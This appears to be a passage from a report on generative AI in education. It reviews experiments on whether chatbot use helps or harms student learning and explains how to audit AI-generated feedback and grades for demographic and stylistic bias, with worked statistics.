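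Researchers have to decide when to test students. An immediate test is easy to organise, but it rewards knowledge that students may forget within days. A test a week or a month later is a better measure of the lasting learning a course is meant to produce. However, some students will drop out of the study or look up the material in the meantime, and forgetting tends to shrink the gap between groups.

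Researchers can fix study time or let students choose it. If everyone gets 35 minutes, the result shows how much students learn from the same amount of study. If students can stop when they like, as with most homework, those with AI may finish early, and the result then includes the effect of studying less.

Researchers also choose whether to test an ordinary chatbot, which answers whatever students ask, or a restricted tutor, which may give only hints. A trial of a restricted tutor is useful to a university that plans to buy one, but it is a poor guide to what happens when students use ChatGPT at home. The choice of control group matters too, because a chatbot will look better compared with a textbook than with a human tutor.

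Finally, some students who are allowed to use AI never open it. Dropping them from the analysis would spoil the random assignment, since they probably differ from the others. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not, and then estimate the effect on actual users:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share of access group using AI − share of control group using AI)

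If access to AI raises scores by 7 points, and 70% of the access group use AI and nobody in the control group does, the effect of use is 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10 points. This assumes that access does not affect the scores of students who don't use AI.

The number of students matters as much as the design. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, researchers need roughly

students per group = 16 ÷ (effect size)²

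Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD takes 64 students per group, but detecting one of 0.2 SD takes 400. Many of the effects in this section are close to 0.2 SD, and none of the experiments has groups of 400. A good pre-test, or testing the same students several times, can reduce the number needed.

### Mathematics lessons in Turkey

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school. *PNAS* published the study in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail.

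In autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely matched one they had practised. Each class was in one of three groups. The control group practised with their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window running on GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

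| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control average | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base, compared with control | +13.7 (48% higher) | −5.4 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor, compared with control | +36.1 (127% higher) | −0.4 (no significant difference) |

The loss is 17% of a low average, or about 0.19 standard deviations. That is small to moderate, but it came from a part of the lesson that was supposed to help.

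Pupils who used GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but did no better on the exam. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in exam scores runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Judged by practice marks alone, both chatbots would have seemed very successful.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were copying GPT Base's answers without taking in the method, right or wrong. The chat logs support this, since the most common message was "What is the answer?" The exam results also suggest that GPT Base did not do harm by teaching wrong methods. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, but pupils did not do significantly worse on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get logically wrong.

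I would be wrong to call the matter closed, however, because the estimates are imprecise.

When the researchers allowed for error rates, the estimated loss on problems that GPT Base always got right was 3.5 points, though the true loss could be zero. Counting practice scores towards pupils' grades may also have encouraged copying. The control classes had no laptops, so the comparison includes any distraction from laptops.

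Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had, so a questionnaire would not have detected the harm.

### Online adults who gave up sooner

The harm does not depend on the AI making mistakes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used a GPT-5 chatbot whose instructions included the solution to every problem.

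This made the chatbot a nearly perfect source of answers. Liu and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and gave half of them the chatbot for a set of problems. They then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control | Difference | Skipped: AI group / control |
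|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% / 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% / 1% |

Experiment 1 has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but almost anyone could solve three with the chatbot. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In Experiment 2, they based exclusions on a short test that participants took before they had the chatbot. The gap in problems solved fell by more than half but was still statistically significant, while the gap in problems skipped was no longer significant.

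The evidence for worse unaided work is therefore stronger than the evidence for lost persistence. Skipping a problem when nothing depends on it is also different from giving up in an exam. The whole session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately, so the effect could be a brief slump after losing a convenient tool. It could also simply result from less practice, since the control group had just worked through 11 similar problems on its own.

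### Better essays without more knowledge

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with essays, in which 117 university students were randomly assigned to four groups in summer 2023. All of them spent two hours reading about the future of education and writing an essay in English, their second language. They then had an hour to revise it. One group had advice from ChatGPT, one from a human expert, and one from a set of automated checking tools, while the fourth had no extra help. ChatGPT could comment on the essay but not write it.

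The ChatGPT group's essays improved about two points more than any other group's. But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they gained on a ten-question knowledge test, or on a second test, in which they applied the ideas to healthcare.

However, this is weak evidence that ChatGPT adds nothing to knowledge. The students did most of their reading before the chatbot appeared. Also, with 35 students in the ChatGPT group and 30 in the control group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large, about 0.7 SD or more. It could easily have missed a loss like the one in Turkey, or a gain of the same size.

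The researchers use "metacognitive laziness" to mean neglecting to plan, monitor and evaluate one's own work. Their evidence is click and keyboard records, which show that the ChatGPT group read less during revision and kept going back to the chatbot. But this group did not plan or monitor significantly less often than the control group, and students with a human expert also read less. Motivation did not differ significantly between the groups either. The ChatGPT group revised differently, but it is unclear whether they were lazier.

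A smaller study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), has caused more debate. Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Each group of 18 wrote under the same condition for three sessions. Eighteen of the participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. They described this as an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

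In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the original study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That standard is stricter than usual, but 18 people per group is few even by the usual one. The critics also object that the original researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data, and did not clearly explain how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. They add that the study's results and discussion sections give opposite accounts of who quoted better in the fourth session.

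The most important objection is that quoting a sentence is not the same as understanding the subject, and people will naturally find it harder to quote a sentence they let ChatGPT write. The search-engine group quoted as well as the group with no tool, which is difficult to explain if handing work to any tool creates a debt. Weaker connectivity could reflect lower effort, a different strategy or shifts in attention. The study gives universities a hypothesis about writing with AI but very little evidence on lost learning.

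### Study time on a mathematics platform

Laboratory studies can't observe how students work unsupervised. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI use in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. If students were using AI to skip work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems.

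Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the relative fall was 26.9% for college students, 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5. In a separate set of placement tests for college mathematics, response times on word problems also fell, but only when the tests were unsupervised. If students had simply become faster at word problems, their response times would have fallen under supervision too.

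The researchers measured learning using 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a problem that 60% of students used to get right, that would mean a fall to about 53%. The estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

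Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use predicts all of these results together. The evidence is strong that students use AI when unsupervised, but weaker that this use caused the fall in supervised scores. If students' reading had become worse since 2022, that could have lowered supervised scores on word problems while AI raised the unsupervised ones. The platform selected the test questions at random, but nobody randomly assigned access to AI, and the researchers could not observe who used it. The study-time records and the placement tests also cover different students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

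### The undergraduates who learned more

The most relevant experiment for universities found a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 undergraduates in spring 2025 at Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont where more than 80% of students already used AI.

Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. All received a short introductory text and could search the web. Half could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o already open on their computer. About 70% of this group used it. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they returned for ten more questions and a second essay, again without help. The researchers had not told them there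 would be another test, and almost nobody had looked anything up.

| | Control average | Effect of AI access | In SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after | 56.3% | +7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| First essay, with AI allowed (0–10) | 5.50 | +0.45 | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Second essay, without AI (0–10) | 4.47 | +0.33 | 0.24 | 0.083 |

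A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI access had no effect. The p-values for the two later results are above the usual 5% threshold. For the test a week later, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to a gain of 8 points. The benefit most likely lasted, and the unaided essays also suggest this, but the experiment does not rule out that it had disappeared.

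The immediate result has a different weakness, which is that students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules by looking things up during the first test. The effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD when Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted this, but only to 0.24 SD when they excluded those the supervisors caught. No student admitted breaking the rules or was caught doing so in the second session, so the later result, though less precise, shows no sign of this problem.

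Both groups studied for about 33 minutes. The share of that time spent on writing was 5.3 percentage points lower in the AI group, and the share spent on reading and searching was 4.4 points higher. This may be how AI helped, since the test covered the reading. Students in the AI group also rated the task as more enjoyable, but this difference could be due to chance.

In Vermont, students who had used AI scored better than the control group but did not rate their own knowledge any higher. Self-ratings therefore did not reflect the benefit, just as they had not reflected the harm in Turkey. Students without AI thought it would have added 25.5 points to their score on the later test, more than six times the measured effect.

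Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that AI will raise learning in general. Students in their laboratory had little else to do with the time, but in ordinary coursework many use AI to finish sooner.

### Augmentation and automation

The researchers explain their results with a simple model in which a student divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. AI can act as a tutor, which makes each minute of research more productive. It can also write the essay, in which case the student's own work no longer improves what they hand in, so they put less effort into both research and writing and learn less. Whether a class learns more or less with AI depends on which use dominates.

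Contractor and Reyes distinguish between *augmentation*, where the user works with the AI, and *automation*, where the AI does the work. A research assistant read the chat logs and classified 61% of AI users as augmentation, 27% as mixed and 9% as automation.

| Difference from control group, in SD | Students | Test straight after | Test a week later | First essay | Second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
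| Augmentation | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Mixed | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Automation | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

According to the abstract, gains fade for automation users, and the averages follow that pattern. But of the 107 students with access to AI, 75 (about 70%) used it, and seven of those (9%) were automation users. The 95% confidence interval for their later test score runs from about 1 SD below the control group to 0.5 SD above it, which is compatible with both severe harm and substantial benefit.

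The classification is also uncertain. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model label the same conversations, the automation group grew from seven students to 18. The sharp fall in the automation users' essay scores is statistically significant but mostly shows that ChatGPT wrote better essays than they did. It does not measure how much they had learned and then forgotten.

The main limitation is that students chose how to use the AI. The seven automation users had answered 43% of the questions correctly before they started, compared with 27% for augmentation users. Students who delegate may also care less about the topic or be in more of a hurry, and either could lower their later scores even if their use of AI had no effect.

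The experiments by Liu and colleagues show how misleading it can be to compare people by how they chose to use AI. In Experiment 2, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the chatbot but said they had not used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Both of these last two groups had worked without AI, so the 12-point gap probably reflects the kind of person who chooses not to use an available chatbot. The same kind of difference could explain much of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores on a pre-test, but it had only three easy problems.

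Contractor and Reyes list other studies with the same pattern. Programmers who asked an AI to explain its code did better than those who delegated to it. In a language-learning experiment, students who copied and pasted heavily scored below the control group's average. Among Chinese secondary students, the loss from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. The consistency is encouraging, but participants in all these studies chose how to use the AI, so the results may reflect differences between the participants rather than the effects of how they used it.

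### The designs side by side

| Study | People | Task | AI | Study time | Control group | Unaided test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | High-school pupils, Turkey | Mathematics practice | Ordinary chatbot, GPT-4 | Fixed lesson | Notes and textbook | Same lesson | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | As above | As above | Hints only, with teachers' solutions | As above | As above | As above | −0.01 SD |
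| Liu and colleagues, Experiments 2 and 3 | Adults online, US | Fractions; reading | Chatbot with the answers, GPT-5 | About 15 minutes in all | Same problems without AI | Immediate | −0.20 and −0.42 SD |
| Fan and colleagues | University students | Revising an essay | Advice only, GPT-4 | Fixed | No extra help | Within a day | No significant difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates, US | New topic and essay | Ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | Web search | Immediate; a week later | +0.28 and +0.21 SD |
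| Rismanchian and colleagues (AI access not randomised) | College students, US | Mathematics coursework | Any, not observed | Free | Graph problems | Later placement test | Odds of a correct answer down 25% |

### What could explain the conflict

The Turkish and American teams both tested students immediately and limited their study time, but they got opposite results. The timing of the test therefore cannot explain the difference, and study time is not a good explanation either.

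However, the American experiment and the platform records could differ because of whether students were free to choose how long they studied. If AI helped students learn 20% more per hour but they studied 27% less, they would learn about 12% less overall (1.20 × 0.73 = 0.88), assuming that learning is proportional to time. None of these studies tested this explanation by random assignment. A university could do so by giving all students access to AI and requiring a randomly chosen half to study for a set time.

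Age alone explains little. The online adults did worse after using AI, and Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework also remembered less later. Researchers cannot assign age at random, so evidence about its effect has to come from comparing studies, which usually differ in other ways too.

The choice of tool matters. In the Turkish school, classes randomly assigned to GPT Tutor scored about 0.18 SD higher on the same exam than classes assigned to GPT Base. But GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so the experiment cannot show which feature helped. Accuracy alone is probably not enough, because Liu and colleagues' chatbot had every solution and people still did worse afterwards. An unrestricted chatbot also does not always do harm, since the Middlebury students had one.

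The type of task is a more promising explanation. The Turkish exam tested procedures that pupils had just been given the chance to practise, so whenever they copied an answer, they missed some of that practice. The Middlebury test covered facts and concepts, which students can learn by reading a good explanation. The reading experiment fits this explanation less well, although its participants could also get each answer directly from the chatbot. No team randomly assigned students either to practise a procedure or to learn about a topic with the same AI, so this explanation rests on comparisons between studies. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference by type of task, length of intervention or model version, but such comparisons can easily miss a real difference.

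The way people used the AI fits the results best. Most of the Turkish pupils with GPT Base asked for answers, as did 61% of the online adults with AI, while most of the Middlebury users asked for explanations. Such a difference could reverse a result even with the same chatbot. For example, if asking for explanations raised a student's score by 0.3 SD and asking for answers lowered it by 0.3 SD, a class in which 80% of students asked for explanations and 20% for answers would gain 0.18 SD on average. If those shares were reversed, the class would lose 0.18 SD.

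Comparing students who chose to use AI differently cannot show whether the type of use affected their learning, but some experiments have randomly assigned instructions or tools that steer students towards explanations and hints. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish one. In four, the steered students scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests, while the other two found no clear benefit. Steering can therefore raise later test scores, but these trials do not show that every student who asks for answers would have learned more by asking for hints.

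How students use AI is probably connected to the task they are given. If a practice problem has a single answer, students are tempted to ask for it, especially when the practice counts towards a grade. They have more reason to ask for an explanation when the topic is unfamiliar and they will be tested on it at the end. A lecturer who wants to know which of these results applies to a course should therefore look at what its assignments reward, as well as which chatbot students use.

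## Checking generated feedback and grades for bias

Individual students can rarely tell whether a name or a label made their feedback worse. Researchers can find out with a *counterfactual audit*, in which they change one detail of the input, keep everything else the same and compare the outputs. Social scientists have long done this by sending employers made-up job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) adapted this method to test current language models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

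### Running an audit

A history department that wants to check a feedback tool could proceed like this:

1. Collect a few hundred real essays from the kind of assignment the tool will handle, and remove the names.
2. Make versions that differ in one cue. This can be a label in the prompt ("the student is an English language learner"), a name, the gendered words in the essay, or the writing style.
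3. Submit every version with the same instructions, several times each.
4. Measure how the outputs for two versions of the same essay differ, in grade or in wording.
5. Submit the unchanged version again, and measure how much those outputs differ from one another.

Step 5 is needed to separate the effect of the cue from random variation between runs. If an essay's grade can vary by half a point between identical runs, a half-point gap between "Emily" and "John" on one essay is very little evidence of bias.

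Each request should be made in a new session, because earlier grades in a conversation become part of the input. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of graduate software engineering courses, found that this history can bias later marks.

Step 2 also needs care because a program that changes "his" to "her" may tidy up a clumsy sentence at the same time. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes a good safeguard, which the researchers used on application essays, résumés and recommendation letters. A language model replaced names and gendered words with placeholders, and the researchers filled these in to make male, female, neutral and original variants. An ordinary text-comparison program then confirmed that the original variant still matched the source document.

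The result of a bias audit can depend on which cue signals the user's demographic group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain label, and the gap between Black and White users sometimes changed direction depending on the cue. The result of an audit that uses only names may therefore not hold for dialect.

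An audit that finds no disparity should also show that it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data to test whether their analysis would detect them. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The history department could run the same test by subtracting 0.3 points from one version's grades and rerunning the analysis.

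### Comparing word counts

Grades are easy to subtract, but feedback is text. One way to compare two sets of comments is to find the words that are unusually common in one of them. Simple ratios work badly, because a word that occurs three times in one set and never in the other has an infinite ratio, probably by luck. Researchers therefore add a *prior*, a small imaginary sample in which each word is as common as in both sets combined. For feedback sets A and B, they calculate

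log-odds in A = ln[(count in A + prior count) ÷ (all other words in A and the prior)]

difference = log-odds in A − log-odds in B

z = difference ÷ √[1 ÷ (count in A + prior count) + 1 ÷ (count in B + prior count)]

The z-score compares the difference with its likely random error, and values above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as significant at the 5% level. Suppose each set contains 10,000 words and the prior adds 1,000 imaginary ones:

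| Word | Count in A | Count in B | Prior count | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grammar" | 60 | 30 | 4.5 | 0.63 | 2.98 |
| "apostrophe" | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.04 | 1.15 |

"Apostrophe" has the larger difference, but only "grammar" passes the test.

With 2,000 different words, though, about 100 would pass by chance even if the two sets came from the same source. The formula also treats every occurrence as independent, so a comment that repeats "grammar" five times counts as five pieces of evidence. Requiring the same word to stand out in the output of several models guards against both problems.

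Recording only whether a comment contains praise would not work, because this measure cannot reveal unequal treatment when every comment contains praise. This happened in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026), where all seven models included praise in all 35 pieces of feedback, and none pointed out errors in more than five.

### Feedback for labelled students

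Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, used the word-count method on feedback for 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that looks like a face. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models to comment as a middle-school English teacher. They then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American", and generated feedback on the same essays again.

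For each label, they kept the 20 words that most distinguished the labelled feedback and were significant for more than one model. The last column below gives the share of the feedback that these words made up, first without any label and then with that label.

| Label (compared with) | More common | Less common | Share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (White) | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, unclear, grammar | 1.0% → 2.9% |
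| Hispanic (White) | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning | 1.7% → 3.7% |
| English learner (no label) | spelling, verb, correct, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Learning disability (no label) | great, let's, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, compelling | 3.3% → 6.6% |
| Female (male) | love, wonderful, empathy | specific, detail, data | 6.1% → 6.7% |

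The essays were identical, so the labels caused these shifts. One comment from GPT-3.5 included a suggestion to write about how community service could empower "young Black leaders", although only the added sentence indicated the student's race.

In their abstract, Tan and colleagues report more praise and less substantive criticism for students identified by race, language or disability. Their word lists support this for race and disability, but feedback for English learners contained more correction, nearly all of it about spelling and grammar, and less comment on the argument. An audit for excess praise alone would have missed this.

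The percentages probably overstate the effect. Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words because they were common in the labelled feedback, then measured how common they were in the same feedback, so some increase was almost guaranteed. Choosing the words from 300 essays and measuring them in the other 300 would have avoided this. The word lists for race and gender depended heavily on the assignment. Only 24–38% of their top words were the same for the community service and Mars essays, compared with 63–72% in the lists for learning needs and motivation.

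When the researchers used names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of labels, the effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. This is fairly reassuring for a lecturer who pastes in an essay with the student's name still on it, but less so for a university that connects a feedback tool to its student records. Phalen, one of the researchers, told Education Week (2026) that nobody knows what student information such tools can access through learning-management systems.

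### Distances between embeddings

Word counts miss differences in phrasing that use no distinctive words. An alternative is to compare the *embeddings* of whole comments, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine distance* between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, treated as arrows. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) ÷ (5×5), or 0.96, so the distance is 0.04. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

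Random differences in grades tend to cancel out because they can be positive or negative, but distances are never negative, so their average is above zero even if the cue has no effect. The distance between the original and the changed version can therefore only be interpreted by comparing it with the distance between two runs of the original.

A *permutation test* estimates how likely a gap this large would be by chance. Suppose the feedback on five essays is compared with the original feedback, and the changed version is farther from it than a second run is by 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, an average of 0.018. If the cue made no difference, the changed version and the second run would be interchangeable, and swapping them would only reverse the sign of that essay's difference. Five essays allow 32 combinations of signs, and only one gives an average as high as 0.018, so the chance of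 such a result is 1 in 32, or about 3%. With hundreds of essays, a computer tries a few thousand random combinations instead of all of them.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, applied embeddings to feedback on 600 school essays that contained gendered words. They tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a list of 192 word pairs, such as "he" and "she", to turn 300 essays with male words into female versions and 300 with female words into male versions. The prompts did not mention the author's gender.

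Changing male words in essays to female ones shifted the feedback significantly for all six models, while the reverse change had no clear effect on any of them. Du and colleagues see this asymmetry as a sign of persistent gender bias. The shifts were small, at 0.008 to 0.011 in cosine distance, which is around 5% of the ordinary variation of 0.15 to 0.21 between two runs on unchanged essays.

Even a reliable shift is not necessarily bias. Feedback on an essay about cowgirls will mention cowgirls, and this alone moves its embedding. The researchers argue that their permutation test accounts for quoted text, but it can't remove a difference that the word swap itself created. A better check would have been to replace all gendered words in the feedback with neutral ones before calculating the embeddings.

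The permutation test is also hard to interpret. Du and colleagues describe matching each piece of feedback with its counterpart for the same essay, then shuffling feedback across all essays. Two comments on the same essay should be much closer than comments on different essays. In the repeated runs of GPT-5 mini, however, the average distances for matched and shuffled feedback were almost the same, at 0.1610 and 0.1612. This may be because the team averaged distances across essays, which would mean the test compared the groups as a whole and not the pairs.

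In a second experiment, the prompt described the author as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school. Feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B differed significantly between John and Emily, with effect sizes from 0.20 to 1.19, while the other three models showed no effect. These prompts changed the name, the pronoun and the type of school together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

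A distance can also show that Emily's feedback differs from John's, but not whose is better, so someone still has to read the comments. Du and colleagues found more exclamations and personal remarks in the feedback for female versions, and more academic vocabulary for male ones. They also report that male students got more support for making their own choices, but this evidence is thin. GPT-4o mini's score for such language was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, the neutral student, so Emily's score was closer to John's than Alex's was.

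### Grades and indirect cues

Melissa Warr and two colleagues ran one of the first audits of AI grading, in which ChatGPT 3.5 graded identical student writing paired with different descriptions of the student. Mishra (2023) reports in *BAIS* that labelling the student Black or White raised the score compared with no label, but the two labels did not produce significantly different scores. Scores differed when the description only hinted at race. *AI in education*, a feature from Warr's university, NMSU, reports lower scores for a student at an "inner-city public school" than for one at an "elite private school", and for a fan of rap than for a fan of classical music.

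One explanation is that the developer trained the model to avoid treating people differently when a prompt mentions race directly. *Racist or just biased?* (2024), a blog post by researchers who worked with Warr, suggests this but says the researchers cannot prove it. It is also hard to attribute the effect of the indirect cues to race alone, because an elite private school suggests money and academic selection, and liking classical music suggests social class. The results do show that irrelevant background details changed the grade, which is reason enough to keep them out of a grading prompt. ChatGPT 3.5 is now obsolete, so the size of the gap is only of historical interest.

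Style is harder to remove because it is part of the essay itself. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 correct answers, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing, and tried to keep the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling or style.

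| Average points lost on essays | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of 12 comparisons was significant. Qwen scored mathematics work with non-native phrasing 0.40 points lower. This makes sense, since an equation is right or wrong however a student introduces it. UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* also found no significant racial bias in scores.

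Jadhav and colleagues report effect sizes of up to 4.25, much larger than the other effects in this field. They divided the average penalty by the spread of the penalties, not the spread of the grades, so a value of 4.25 means that nearly every essay lost about the same amount. The 1.90-point penalty is a better guide to the harm.

The main weakness is that the researchers wrote the answers and the altered versions themselves. Rewriting an argument in slang can make it vaguer, and no independent marker checked that the content was equally good. If the rewriting lost some of the reasoning, part of the penalty was fair. A university could repeat the test with real essays and ask two lecturers who don't know its purpose to check that both versions of each essay make the same argument.

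Some auditors ask a model to choose between students instead of grading them. In *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, Baldwin has a model pick which of two students deserves an award. This can reveal a slight preference that whole-number grades would hide, but the choice also depends on the order in which the candidates are listed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured, so auditors should present each pair in both orders.

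### From an average gap to the pass mark

Suppose a university grades 200 essays from 0 to 10, once with label A and once with label B. Grades with label B are on average 0.15 points lower, and the differences between the paired grades have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average difference, is

standard error = 0.8 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.057

The gap of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.26, which excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant. The same gap would not be significant with only 50 essays, and even a gap of 0.02 would be significant with 20,000.

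The consequences for students depend on how many are near the pass mark. If the differences follow a bell curve and 10% of students fall within each one-point band around the pass mark, about eight of the 200 would pass with label A but fail with label B. About five would do the reverse because of random variation in the grades. The bias therefore accounts for a net three extra fails, which is too few to detect in an audit of this size because a split of eight to five could easily be luck. Across 10,000 students, it would account for about 150. A university should report both the average gap and the number of results that changed in each direction.

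Grading can be unfair even if it ignores every demographic cue. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated with human scores to a similar degree (0.47 to 0.56), but the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. With a pass mark of 600, one model, Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by the human scores. After Sunkavalli adjusted the model's scores using 100 human-marked essays, this fell to 10%, but another 16% of essays then wrongly passed.

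Model updates can cause similar problems. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores on the same essays by 133 points. If a department's supplier made such a change between the autumn and spring deadlines, students who submitted in spring would lose marks. If most part-time students submitted in spring, the grading would appear biased against them, even though no prompt had mentioned them.

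### Second-language writers and university work

The largest audit of second-language writing is Gayed (2026). *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* used a version of Google's Gemma 3, trained to score essays, on 12,100 essays by native speakers of 11 languages. The essays came from TOEFL, an English test that many universities require for admission. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay, not the exact human score. Within the same band, the model scored speakers of four European languages 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

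Gayed suggests that the model may penalise features of writing that come from a person's first language, or that the essays may differ in quality in ways the broad bands hide. The published figures fit the second explanation well. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. If German speakers write better English overall, their medium-band essays will also tend to be near the top of that band, and a fair model would score them higher. The order of the 11 languages by the model's apparent favouritism is almost the same as their order by share of high-band essays, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. The model may still be biased, but the audit is much weaker evidence of that than the size of the dataset suggests.

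Gayed compared essays by different people, not versions of the same essay as in a counterfactual audit. An earlier test that also compared different people's essays has a similar problem. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) describes this test, run by the Educational Testing Service, which develops TOEFL. GPT-4o gave more than 13,000 anonymised essays an average of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human markers. For Asian American students the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap 0.2 points wider than for students overall.

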